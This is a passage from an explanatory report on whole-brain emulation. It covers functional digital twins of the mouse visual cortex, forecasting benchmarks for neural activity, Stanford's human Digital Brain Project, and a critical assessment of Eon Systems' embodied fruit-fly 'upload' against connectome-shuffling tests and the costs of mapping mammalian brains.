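Here r is the predicted activity, the h's are the features at the location chosen for the neuron, and the w's are weights for how much the neuron depends on each feature. Two coordinates for the location, 512 weights and the constant b make 515 numbers per neuron. All the neurons share everything else in the core.

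During training, a program compares the predicted activity r with the recorded activity y and adjusts the whole network to reduce the sum of r − y · ln r over all neurons and moments. If the recorded activity is 2, a prediction of 1 scores 1.00, a prediction of 4 scores 1.23, and the correct prediction scores 0.61, the lowest possible. The program repeats this many thousands of times with short pieces of video.

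The twin uses the same kind of algorithm as ChatGPT only in a loose sense. *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, a podcast episode from Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, where one of the project's leaders works, says that the two share the same kind. Wang and colleagues tried adding attention, the central mechanism of large language models. This made little difference when they had plenty of data and gave worse results when they had little, and their final network uses older methods.

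### How accurate the mouse twin is

The team tested the twin by comparing its predictions with the mice's real responses to videos that were not used in training. A neuron's response to the same video varies, so they played each test video repeatedly and averaged the responses. Some noise remains after averaging, so they divided the correlation between the prediction and the average by the highest correlation that a perfect model could reach. If a perfect model could reach 0.8 and the twin reaches 0.52, the twin's score is 0.65.

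Squaring the score roughly estimates how much of the neuron's repeatable behaviour the twin explains, about 42% for a score of 0.65. The averaging removes whatever the neuron did on only one of the showings, so the score doesn't measure that part of its activity.

The team's main result is about transfer to new animals. They trained one core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, about 66,000 neurons in all, and then froze it. For each of four new mice, they fitted only the other three parts and compared the resulting model with an entire network trained on that mouse alone.

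| Test | Network trained on one mouse | Network with the shared core |
|---|---|---|
| Video needed for a median score above 0.65 in all four new mice | More than 60 minutes | Less than 30 minutes |
| Video needed for a median score above 0.55 on drifting striped patches | More than an hour | 16 minutes |
| Median scores for the MICrONS mouse | 0.48 to 0.65 | 0.58 to 0.76 |

The result in the second row is the most impressive, because the training videos showed natural scenes and the network had never seen the striped patches. The shared core also improved predictions for still photographs, flashing dots, moving dots and drifting noise. This is progress, because models of this kind usually do badly on images unlike those in their training data. However, the mice were always watching a screen with their heads fixed.

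A new mouse still needs its own recordings, because the core can't supply the 515 numbers for an unrecorded neuron. The transfer shows that the visual systems of different mice have a lot in common, which cuts the recording time by roughly half or more.

An accurate twin can save time in the laboratory. To test accuracy, Wang and colleagues measured each neuron's preferred angle for lines or edges in about 30,000 neurons from three mice, then repeated the measurement on the same neurons in the twin. The two measurements typically differed by 4 degrees for the 11% of neurons with the strongest preferences in the twin, and by 7 degrees for a broader group of 43%. Researchers can also search a twin for the image that should excite a neuron most, then show that image to the real mouse.

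### The cubic millimetre

Wang and colleagues also used the shared core to build a twin of another mouse, the one studied in MICrONS, a project to record and map the same piece of brain. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons over 14 sessions while the mouse watched videos. They then cut up a cubic millimetre of its visual cortex, imaged it with an electron microscope and reconstructed about 500 million synapses. Brain modellers almost never have both activity recordings and a wiring map from the same tissue.

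The team had to fit all 14 sessions into as short a period as possible, so each provided only 42 minutes of training data on average. This makes the twin especially useful, because researchers can keep showing it new images after the mouse has died. Stanford Medicine (2025) describes this as a virtually unlimited number of experiments on "essentially the same animal". That is fair for experiments on what the recorded neurons respond to, but an experiment on learning or hunger would need parts of the animal that the twin lacks.

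Stanford Medicine also reports that the twin could predict the neurons' locations, cell types and connections. From the 512 weights alone, a simple classifier identified which of four visual areas a neuron was in 68% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. It identified which of 11 cell types a neuron was 32% of the time, compared with 9% by guessing. The twin had seen no anatomy during training, so these results mean that a neuron's responses contain some information about its structure.

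Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, found that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect than the closeness of their branches would predict. This corrects the kind of wiring that Blue Brain generated from touching branches. But similar responses only shift the odds that two neurons connect, so nobody could work out the mouse's wiring diagram from its digital twin.

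Even a twin that predicted every connection correctly would not use those connections to compute its neurons' activity. In the formula above, a neuron's activity depends only on the core's features, not on other neurons' activity. Deleting a thousand neurons from the twin would therefore not change how the rest respond, whereas in a living mouse it would change the responses of neurons that received input from those thousand.

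### Forecasting the activity of a whole brain

The mouse twin predicts responses to a video. Other groups set a harder task, predicting what a brain will do next from what it has just been doing. The larval zebrafish is the best animal for this because it is so small and transparent that a microscope can film nearly all of its brain at once.

In 2025, Jan-Matthis Lueckmann and colleagues published *ZAPBench*, a standard test for forecasts of neural activity. It uses recordings of more than 70,000 neurons in one fish, made over about two hours while the fish saw various moving patterns. A model receives recent activity and has to forecast roughly the next 30 seconds for every neuron. Laboratories can compare their results because they all use the same data and measure of error, which is rare in this field. The first models did better than simple rules such as predicting each neuron's average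 activity, but Lueckmann and colleagues concluded that there was plenty of room for improvement.

Comparing models with the simple rules is important because the calcium signal rises and fades slowly. Predicting that the next image will look like the last one is often nearly right, so a model can seem very accurate one step ahead without capturing anything about how the brain works. To predict further ahead, many models have to use their own predictions as input in place of recordings, so errors build on earlier errors. An error that grows by 10% at each step is about 17 times as large after 30 steps.

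In *Scaling Properties for Artificial Neural Network Models of a Small Nervous System* (2024), Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained several kinds of network on recordings from 284 roundworms, collected from different laboratories. The networks' error in predicting the next step fell steadily as the team added data. But when the networks had to continue from their own predictions, the forecasts stayed useful for some tens of seconds at most, while a worm lives for two or three weeks.

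A model that fails at long forecasts isn't necessarily wrong, since the worm's activity may be chaotic, and a touch or a smell can change it at any time. The softer test from the 2008 roadmap would be fairer, because it requires only activity that a real worm might have produced.

Unlike the worm data, the zebrafish benchmark uses recordings from a fish whose synapses researchers are also mapping, so they will be able to test whether adding its wiring improves the forecasts. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues reported that several larval zebrafish brains had been imaged with electron microscopes and traced by software, but that people were still correcting the results.

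### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

On 2 November 2026, Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute announced that it would try the functional route on people. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people over five years, or around 140 hours per person, and train an AI model on them. Mark and Mary Stevens are funding the project, with more money from Clara Wu Tsai. Stanford has not said how much they are giving.

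The work will proceed in ten campaigns, each covering a different kind of mental activity. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes the first, in which volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. The team plans to test the model on conditions left out of the training and on other groups' data, and to compare it with simpler models. It also promises to make the data and models freely available to researchers. Chan's *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (2026) reported on 11 November that the researchers were still waiting for ethical approval to recruit volunteers.

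They can't use the mouse methods, which require opening the skull and changing the animal's genes, so they will use two kinds of scanner. The first, functional MRI (fMRI), measures blood oxygen and blood flow, which increase where neurons have been very active. Stanford's powerful version can distinguish places about a millimetre apart. The second, OPM-MEG, is a wearable helmet that measures the magnetic fields produced by the brain's electrical currents. It tracks them to the millisecond but locates their sources poorly.

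Functional MRI gives a single number for each small block of brain. Even a block one millimetre on each side, which is small for a scanner, contains about 64,000 neurons on average. If half of them respond to faces and the other half respond equally strongly to houses, the number is the same whichever the person sees. The scanner also detects neural activity through changes in blood flow, which take several seconds to peak, and a busy neuron may fire hundreds of spikes in that time. Zanichelli and colleagues say that methods like these do not provide the detail an emulation needs, and cover them only briefly in their report.

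Stanford's team hopes to get around this with a model fitted to both kinds of scan and to the volunteers' behaviour. Their "super-resolution" hypothesis is that such a model will show brain activity in finer detail than either scanner can, perhaps as finely as electrodes inside the brain. Combining the scans should help with the timing and location of large-scale activity, since one scanner is better at timing and the other at location. But the volunteers will use the scanners one after the other, so the model can only combine brain activity that is the same both times.

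There is good reason to doubt that the hypothesis holds down to single neurons. A program that sharpens a blurred photograph adds details typical of photographs, and it can produce a convincing face that belongs to nobody. A brain model could likewise fill in activity that is plausible but wrong. The team could test this directly in patients who already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, if it fixed its predictions before seeing the recordings.

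Groups including Meta have built models that predict fMRI responses. Meta trained its model, TRIBE v2, on scans of more than 700 volunteers, and says the model can predict responses in people it has no scans of. That would be useful for studying what human brains have in common. These predictions can't reveal much about an individual, because without data from that person they can only reflect what the person shares with others.

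### Many circuits with the same output

More data would improve all of these models, but no amount of the same kind of data would settle some questions. A slightly larger version of the three-neuron animal shows why. Suppose its touch sensor, A, connects to two relay neurons, B1 and B2, which both connect to the motor neuron, C. As before, C has a background push of 25 millivolts and fires 62 times a second. A touch activates both relays, which together add 10 millivolts, so C fires 118 times a second and the animal darts.

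The recordings show that the two contributions add up to 10, but not what each one is. Here are three possibilities:

| Push from B1 and B2, in millivolts | C's spikes a second after a touch | The same, with B1 dead | The same, with a drug that halves inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 118 | 62 | 118 |
| 5 and 5 | 118 | 91 | 118 |
| 30 and −20 | 118 | 0 | 170 |

A functional model fitted to data from a million touches would predict the second column perfectly. But those data could not be used to distinguish between the rows, because B1 and B2 were always active together. After B1 dies, the first animal ignores a touch, the second darts more slowly and the third freezes.

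Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder showed in 2004 that this happens easily in a more realistic circuit. Their paper, *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, is about a small group of neurons that moves a lobster's stomach by firing in a repeating sequence. Prinz and her colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, varying the strengths of the synapses and the properties of the cells. About 450,000 versions, or 2%, produced a rhythm like the real one. Some of these differed greatly from each other. A synapse could be strong in one version and weak or missing in another.

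This suggests that a model can behave normally without exactly the right values, which is good news for emulation if normal behaviour is the only goal. However, versions with the same rhythm may respond differently when a synapse fails.

The same uncertainty affects medical models used to infer causes from scans. UA.News' *Naukowcy stworzyli 6 986 cyfrowych modeli mózgu do badań nad demencją* describes a study in which researchers built a model for each of 6,986 people, some of them with dementia. Each model has 90 connected regions, and the researchers adjusted its values until it reproduced the person's resting fMRI. They used those values to estimate properties such as the balance between excitation and inhibition. The estimates of each region's excitability correlated with the amount of grey matter there, which is independent evidence that the estimates are meaningful. The researchers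 next want to test whether the models can predict the effect of a treatment.

### What a wiring diagram adds

In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied how much a connectome reduces this uncertainty. They trained artificial "student" networks to imitate "teacher" networks that stood in for a brain. Each student had the teacher's exact connection strengths but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as how easily each one fires. A researcher with an excellent connectome and no recordings would have roughly the same information about a real brain.

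The wiring alone often wasn't enough to reproduce the teacher's activity. Student networks with the same wiring could learn the same task while most of their neurons behaved quite differently from the teacher's. When the students also had to match the recorded activity of a small number of the teacher's neurons, their other neurons usually matched too. Students trained to match the recordings without the wiring reproduced the activity of the recorded neurons but not the others.

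The toy animal shows why it helps to combine the two kinds of data. Suppose a connectome shows that B1 and B2 each have ten excitatory synapses on C, and that each relay adds 0.05 millivolts for every spike a second it fires. To add 10 millivolts, the two must fire 200 times a second between them, but the connectome doesn't show how many of those spikes come from each. If a recording of B1 alone shows that it fires 120 times a second, B2 must fire 80 times, even though nobody has recorded it. The model can also predict that if B1 dies, B2 will add 4 millivolts and C will fire about 85 times a second. Without the connectome, the recording of B1 wouldn't show how strongly B1 affects C.

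In a large network, the number of neurons researchers have to record depends mainly on how many independent patterns the activity contains, and much less on the network's size. If the activity of 10,000 neurons is mostly a mixture of 20 patterns, a few dozen well-chosen recordings might be enough. This is encouraging because maps of large brains will probably be available long before anyone can record all their neurons. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's method can also help researchers choose which neurons to record first.

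The theory is weak in assuming that the student has the right connection strengths. Real connectomes give only synapse counts, and in Randi and colleagues' worm experiments even the best-fitting strengths reproduced the measured responses poorly, partly because neuropeptides carry signals between neurons outside the wiring. The theory would need to include these signals before it could be used to estimate how many recordings a real brain requires.

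### What a fitted model can be asked

A functional model is well suited to predicting how a brain will respond to new inputs of a familiar kind. Researchers can already use the mouse twin to choose images for experiments and to compare thousands of neurons under identical conditions. The twin also captures one causal relationship, the effect of images on neurons, because the experimenters chose what the mouse saw. They did not switch any neurons on or off, so the twin does not capture how neurons affect each other.

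Damage and drugs raise that second kind of question. Daniel Yamins, a researcher on the Stanford project, told Chan that he would like to know where to disturb a diseased brain to make it healthy. As Stanford describes them, the planned campaigns will record people in scanners as they look, listen, remember and speak. A model trained only on these recordings might identify regions that behave unusually in patients, but its predictions of what happens when a doctor stimulates one of them would be guesses. Reliable predictions would require recordings of brains under stimulation, for instance by magnetic coils held against the head, or a model whose internal structure matches the causal structure of the brain.

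Some new situations differ more from the training data than others. The mouse twin, trained on natural scenes, also worked for striped patches, but nobody has shown that it would work for a mouse running freely through a field, hungry or afraid. Wang and colleagues say that it models only parts of the visual system under passive viewing, and they want to extend it to animals that move about.

A digital twin fitted to brain recordings can't capture a memory that never affected them. The AI tool Brain-IT can reconstruct a picture from the fMRI of someone looking at it, but according to Live Science's *This AI finds patterns in visual brain activity and turns them into pictures*, it can't reproduce memories or imagined scenes. Better scans may eventually capture a memory while a person is recalling it. But if the person never recalls it in the scanner, the training data contain no trace of it,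 and two people who differ only in that memory would get the same twin.

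## The simulated fly with a body and the claim of an upload, 2025–2026

The fly brain models of 2024 had no bodies. Simulated sugar could activate MN9, the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, but this moved nothing and could not change the model's next taste input. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a simulated fly that walks to food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Whether that description is fair depends on which of the fly's movements came from the copied brain and which came from software already trained to move a fly's body.

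### Bodies that learned to walk

Two detailed models of the whole fly body are freely available. Both run in MuJoCo, a program that calculates forces, contacts and joint movements. Eon used one of them, NeuroMechFly v2, from the Swiss institute EPFL. The model has 87 joints, simulated vision and smell, and a shape taken from an X-ray scan of a real fly.

Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025) describe the other simulated fly in *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*. They took a female fly apart, imaged the pieces under a microscope and built a computer model of her from 67 parts that can move in 102 independent ways. The model's feet can stick to ceilings, and its wings push against simulated air.

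A body like this collapses unless something controls its joints. Vaxenburg and colleagues used imitation learning, a kind of reinforcement learning in which a program scores higher the more closely it copies an expert. The experts were real flies, recorded walking for a total of about 64 minutes. An ordinary artificial neural network received the state of the body and a steering command, such as "forward and slightly left", and sent instructions to the joints. Training adjusted the network so that the model's body and legs followed the real flies' movements more closely. After about a billion simulated steps, the model fly could follow new paths with a realistic gait. It learned to fly from less than a minute of recorded flight.

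None of this network comes from a connectome. It does roughly the job of the fly's nerve cord, which turns the brain's commands into leg and wing movements, but Vaxenburg and colleagues did not intend it as an exact model. On the strict definition it is a simulation, though a very good one.

NeuroMechFly's walking doesn't come from a connectome either. Vaxenburg and colleagues describe its basic walking controller as hand-designed, with a trained controller above it. Eon Systems says it slightly modified existing controllers trained to imitate walking flies.

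### How the Eon fly works

Eon connected this body to Shiu's whole-brain model. The program calculates the brain's response to the current sensory input, simulates the body for 15 milliseconds, and passes the body's new state back to the brain. Eon acknowledges that 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours. A fly's wings beat about 200 times a second, or about three times in that interval.

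Someone had to decide which events in the virtual world activate which neurons, and what the body should do when certain neurons fire:

| Behaviour | What activates the brain model | Neurons the program reads | What happens in the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grooming | Virtual dust, through touch neurons of the antennae | Antennal descending neurons | A controller moves the front legs |
| Turning | Mainly taste | DNa01 and DNa02 | The walking controller steers |
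| Walking forwards | Mainly taste | oDN1 | The walking controller sets the speed |
| Feeding | Sugar on the legs or proboscis | MN9 | The fly feeds |

Most of the neurons in the third column are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. Eon's choices are sensible, because experiments on real flies have linked each neuron to the behaviour Eon uses it for. But a fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which work in groups, and Eon reads only a handful. The company also had to choose how strongly dust should stimulate the antennae and how sharply the fly should turn when DNa02 fires. It describes such mappings as "somewhat arbitrarily chosen by hand".

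Eon compares this to predicting what a car will do from the positions of the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. The approach is reasonable for predicting where the fly goes, but it means that the leg movements, the most lifelike part of the video, are evidence about the controllers and not about the brain model.

Suppose, for example, that a programmer connects the three-neuron animal's motor neuron, C, to a ready-made animated fish that swims faster when C fires more often. The fish swims well whether the relay neuron, B, excites C or inhibits it. If the programmer has given B the wrong effect, the mistake shows only when somebody touches the fish and it darts instead of freezing.

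### The announcement and the technical post

Alex Wissner-Gross, Eon's co-founder, announced the result in much stronger terms than the company later used. Futurism quotes him as calling it "a copy of a biological brain" and "not a reinforcement learning policy mimicking biology". That is a fair description of the brain model, whose wiring comes from electron microscopy, but it isn't true of the legs. Their controllers were trained by imitation learning, according to Eon's own post of 10 March, and *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a 2025 review, classes imitation learning as a family of reinforcement learning methods.

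In the extract published by Human Progress, Wissner-Gross also wrote that neural activity passes through "the complete connectome" before motor commands flow out. But the FlyWire map ends at the neck, so it contains none of the circuits that move a fly's legs. He also claimed that this was the first whole-brain emulation to close the loop from perception to action. Shlizerman and Kim's 2019 model of a worm arguably did so earlier. It includes 279 of the worm's 302 neurons (92%), and forces on its body affect their activity.

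Eon is far more careful in its technical post. The fly's visual system, which uses Lappalainen's model, produces realistic-looking activity that Eon calls somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does. In the brain model, neurons that detect an approaching object activate escape neurons, but Eon had not yet connected this response to an escape by the body. Eon also says the results should not "yet be interpreted as a proof that structure alone is sufficient" for a fly's whole range of behaviour. It expects that a broader range will probably require learning, more detailed connections to the body and more recordings.

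Wissner-Gross had drawn nearly the opposite lesson, writing that if a fly brain can close the loop, the question for a mouse "becomes one of scale, not of kind". The technical post gives good reasons to doubt this. Most of the problems it lists, such as missing internal states, missing learning and guessed connections to the body, would remain on a larger computer.

The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had released code for the brain model, which had essentially been public since 2024, but not for the new part that connected it to a body. In *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*, a blogger describes rebuilding part of the system in about three days from the company's description. The rebuild makes the basic claim more believable, but without the original code, outsiders can't tell how much the fly's route to the food depends on the numbers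 Eon chose.

### How the Eon fly scores

Eon says it is drafting its own framework for rating the fidelity of emulations and uploads. In the meantime, the seven scales that Zanichelli and colleagues use work well enough:

| Scale | The Eon fly | Minimal brain emulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Synapse counts from a real fly, with predicted signs | Yes |
| Neurons covered | 91% of the brain if the 2024 model is unchanged, and no nerve cord | Yes at the 90% threshold, no at 95% |
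| Cell types | Neurons differ only in wiring and sign, except in the visual model | Doubtful |
| Neuron model | Point neurons | Yes |
| Timing | Individual spikes | Yes |
| Plasticity | None | Not required |
| Neuromodulation | None | Not required |

The brain model therefore comes close to meeting the minimum, a real achievement that mostly dates from 2024. But these scales cover only the inside of a brain model, and Eon's new contribution is the connection between brain and body.

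The simulated fly does worse on the separate scales for behaviour. It has a few behaviours, cannot learn, and shows nothing that distinguishes it from other flies. Eon's post doesn't compare the simulated fly's path, speed or grooming with those of real flies. "Upload" is the hardest word to defend, since nobody has tested whether the model kept anything the original fly had learned.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

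A group in Seattle posted a deliberately absurd reply two weeks after Eon's announcement, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the roundworm's 302-neuron network to the fly body and got the body to walk.

They randomly assigned signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, so a neuron that detects smells in a real worm might receive the angle of a knee. They left the worm's network untrained and trained a second network, the decoder, to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs. The simulated fly walks realistically, with well-coordinated legs, although a worm has no legs and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total.

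All the learning took place in the decoder. Brunton and colleagues conclude that realistic behaviour is not evidence that the simulated brain is realistic when a trained network connects it to the body. They consider a model an emulation only if its parts keep their biological meaning.

By that standard, Eon's fly is much better than the sphinx. Its sugar neurons respond to sugar, its grooming neurons cause grooming, and Eon did not train a decoder on the whole brain's output. The sphinx is therefore a strong reason not to judge such models by their videos, but it doesn't show that Eon's brain model is meaningless.

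The reviewers of the sphinx paper liked the demonstration but found gaps in the argument. One pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the decoder might have been using a real rhythm in the worm's network. Another asked how Brunton and colleagues could have discovered that their model was useless if they hadn't known it from the start. A third told them to test their claim that a randomly connected network would do just as well.

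### The male fly's brain and nerve cord

*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published in *Cell* on 3 September 2026, maps the whole central nervous system of a male fly, with the brain and nerve cord still joined at the neck. Eon's fly had lacked such a map. In *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology reports that it contains about 166,700 neurons and calls it the largest whole-brain connectome to date. A complete connectome of a female brain and nerve cord was released shortly before.

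According to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, the team cut the tissue into 66 pieces and ran seven electron microscopes for a year. Correcting the tracing took 44 person-years. That is a little over half an hour of work per neuron, about the same as for the earlier FlyWire map.

Reports disagreed about the number of connections. UKRI gives 124 million and Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, give 125 million, but others gave 300 million. The preprint of the *Cell* paper, Berg, Beckett and colleagues' *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), contains the figures needed to reconcile them. Software detected 312 million sites where a neuron receives a signal, which rounds to the larger number. For 40.1% of these, or 125 million, people have checked both the sending and the receiving neuron, and these are the connections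 a modeller can use. They form 25.6 million links between pairs of neurons, an average of about five connections per link. Even these connections are not certain, since roughly one in five of the software's detections is wrong, and it misses about one in five real sites.

The nerve cord contains the neurons that drive the legs and wings. In the male map, the leg circuits alone have about 10,000 neurons, including 381 motor neurons, and Eon's fly has none of them. The cord also does much more than relay signals from the brain. Berg and colleagues found that ascending neurons, which run from the cord up to the brain, make about as many synapses on the cord's own neurons as descending neurons do. A model that includes both the brain and the cord could in principle carry a signal from the eye or tongue to a particular leg muscle, without anyone choosing a few descending neurons to read.

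The new map could also replace some of Eon's guesses. One of three companion papers traces the fly's taste neurons into the brain and on towards the circuits for swallowing and walking, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. Eon's fly finds its food by taste, so the map shows which routes its signals should take.

### Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber

Within days, programmers were posting videos of the male fly's brain playing computer games. Alex Wormuth connected it to the shooting game Doom. According to Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026), each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, and the program turns the resulting activity into key presses. When the player takes damage, two dopamine cells get a pulse. The pulse can produce learning only if the program also has a rule that changes the network's connections, though HotHardware's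 *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* calls the arrangement a biological learning loop.

Jessica Paquette used the map to play Super Mario 64, with code written entirely by an AI model. Mario mostly jumped and bumped into walls. Others put the fly into Minecraft or had it play Beat Saber, a game in which the player slices blocks in time to music.

Patrick Mineault, who had written about the connectome before, looked for the source code behind these videos. He concluded that most of the demos whose source he found do not run a full loop from sensation to movement through the fly's wiring. The maker of the Beat Saber demo said it was overtrained on one track and didn't work on others. A network that has memorised one song can swing at the right moments without responding much to the blocks.

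In other projects, the programmers trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, as in the sphinx, or trained the connectome model's own values until it could do the task. Mineault says that in these cases the connectome is "beside the point". He considers a full loop through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem, and he says that no one has uploaded a fly. He is also pleased that so many people are playing with real scientific data.

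### Shuffling the wiring

A programmer can test whether a demo needs the fly's wiring by shuffling the connections between neurons. If A connects to B and C connects to D, a swap connects A to D and C to B, so each neuron keeps the same number of inputs and outputs. After enough swaps, the network has the same general shape as the fly's, but its neurons have the wrong partners. If the demo involved training, the programmer trains the shuffled network from scratch in the same way. If it then plays Doom equally well, the demo would have worked with almost any large network.

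Shiu's brain model passed a similar test with sugar in 2024, but Eon's post reports no such test for the fly with a body. A shuffled version of that fly would probably fail to eat. But its gait should look just as good whenever something activated oDN1, because the controllers would be unchanged.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, did make the comparison for a trained model. They used the FlyWire brain as the core of a controller for Vaxenburg's fly body. The connections stayed fixed, but training set the properties of each neuron and the layers that carried signals in and out. The network first learned to copy Vaxenburg's existing controller and then improved by trial and error. The team gave other networks the same training and measured how far each one's fly strayed from the intended direction while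 walking at 3 centimetres a second:

| Network | Error walking straight | Error turning at about 400 degrees a second |
|---|---|---|
| Fly wiring | 5.6 degrees | 8.3 degrees |
| Shuffled fly wiring | 7.8 degrees | 13.6 degrees |
| Ordinary neural network | 7.2 degrees | 13.9 degrees |
| Completely random wiring | 11.3 degrees | 125.4 degrees |

The fly's real wiring gave the best results and learned fastest, but its advantage was modest. On the straight, the shuffled network was only about two degrees worse. Because the shuffled network could also walk, a video of the connectome-based fly walking would prove very little.

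Even that advantage is hard to interpret. The fly network used signed synapse counts as weights, while every connection in the others had the same strength, though Jin and colleagues report that the fly wiring still outperformed the others without its weights. They also counted glutamate as excitatory. Shiu's model gave many more false alarms under that assumption, but their network still learned to walk, presumably because training compensated for the wrong signs.

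### Walking circuits in the nerve cord

A cleaner test leaves out the training. In 2025 Sarah Pugliese and her colleagues simulated the nerve cord directly from its wiring. When they switched on DNg100, a descending neuron that makes flies walk forwards, the leg motor neurons began to fire rhythmically. By removing neurons from the model, the team traced the rhythm to a circuit of three neurons, which worked in four connectome datasets.

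Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, asked whether such a result depends on the fly's particular wiring. They modelled the leg circuits of two male flies, one from the new map and one from an earlier map of the cord. They adjusted only the overall strength of the connections, the relative strength of inhibition and the strength of the input to DNg100. For each fly they also built 30 shuffled networks, some of which kept much of the original structure, such as the number of connections between the circuits for different legs. They searched for the best settings in the same way for every network, real or shuffled.

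In one fly, 9 of the 30 shuffled networks were at least as rhythmic as the real one, and in the other, 14 were. Rhythmic networks are therefore common, which helps explain why a worm's brain can appear to walk.

Walking also requires opposing muscles to take turns, so that the one that bends a joint relaxes while the one that straightens it pulls. Guan and colleagues measured this with a score:

S = average over all opposing pairs of G × (−ρ)

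Here ρ is the correlation between the activity of the two groups of motor neurons. A pair that alternates perfectly has a correlation of −1 and adds 1 to the total, and a pair that always fires together subtracts 1. G is 1 if both groups are active enough to count and 0 if they aren't.

The real wiring scored 0.31 in the new map, while no shuffled network scored above 0.15. In the older map, the real wiring scored 0.17 and the shuffled networks at most 0.08. The real wiring scored higher because neurons that excite one muscle also suppress the opposing muscle through other cells, an arrangement the physiologist Charles Sherrington proposed more than a century ago. Only the two real networks had it. When the team swapped inputs between the motor neurons of opposing muscles, S fell below zero, meaning the opposing muscles pulled at the same time. Swapping inputs among neurons for the same muscle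 group preserved at least 81% of the score.

This is the best evidence so far that the wiring itself contains part of how a fly walks, partly because the team wrote down most of its criteria before seeing the results. The simulation is still far from a walking fly. Its score of 0.31 is low because only nine of the 20 opposing pairs in the new map contributed. Most of those nine were at the joint where the leg meets the body, and the joints near the foot did little. The result also depends on treating glutamate as inhibitory. In earlier, shorter simulations that treated it as excitatory, the real wiring lost its advantage over some of the shuffled networks.

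Guan and colleagues' model has no body either, so it gets no feedback from legs touching the ground. To give it a body, researchers would have to match each motor neuron to the right muscle and each sensory neuron to the right sensor. Brunton and colleagues say that biologists have done this for only some of the thousands of such neurons in the fly connectomes, and the simulated bodies available so far don't have realistic muscles for the motor neurons to drive.

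## Scaling up to mouse and human brains, 2023–2026

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, and a human has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. To repeat the fly work on either, researchers would have to map the brain's wiring, run the resulting model on a computer, and record enough neural activity to set the values that the wiring map doesn't provide. Computing is the furthest along of the three, since two groups have already run networks with as many neurons as a human brain. Mapping a mouse brain is still far too expensive, though the price is falling, and nobody has a workable plan for recording every neuron in a mammal.

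### What a mouse map would cost

In 2023, Wellcome, a British research charity, estimated the cost of mapping a complete mouse connectome. According to Asimov Press, it expected imaging the brain with 20 electron microscopes to take about five years and cost $200–300 million. Correcting the traced neurons by hand would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, adapts the same estimate and adds about $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the neurons with software. On these figures, human correction accounts for 86–95% of the total cost.

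Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that the correction work would take about 100,000 person-years with today's technology. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is nearly three hours per neuron, compared with about half an hour for the fly.

Multiplying a cost per neuron by the number of neurons gives a rough idea of how far prices have to fall:

| Cost per neuron | Mouse, 70 million neurons | Human, 86 billion neurons |
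|---|---|---|
| $16,500, the first worm map | $1.2 trillion | $1,400 trillion |
| $100, recent larval zebrafish work | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1.43, the price if a mouse map cost $100 million | $100 million | $123 billion |

The zebrafish row is probably too optimistic, because neurons in a larval fish are tiny. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a larva has about 100,000 neurons in 0.08 cubic millimetres. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) gives a volume of around 500 cubic millimetres for a mouse brain and about 1,200,000 for a human brain. The mouse has nine times as much tissue per neuron as the fish. If cost is proportional to volume, $100 per neuron becomes about $900, and the mouse map costs over $60 billion. Wellcome's estimate is between this figure and the one in the zebrafish row.

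### The claim of $100 million in five years

Schons, who led the 2025 field report, writes in his essay for Asimov Press that brain emulation seemed absurd to him when he read Wellcome's numbers. He now thinks three recent advances could produce a map of a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million.

In expansion microscopy, researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells and pulls everything in it apart evenly. If the tissue grows to 20 times its width, a light microscope that blurs anything under 250 nanometres can separate details that were originally about 12 nanometres apart. In practice, Zanichelli and colleagues report a resolution of around 20 nanometres, which is good enough to trace the neurons in a piece of mouse cortex. Other groups have imaged entire expanded mouse brains far faster than an electron microscope could, but at lower resolution. Imaging a whole brain at the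 finer resolution is a much bigger job. A brain that grows 20-fold in every direction has 8,000 times its original volume, so a mouse's half a cubic centimetre would fill about four litres.

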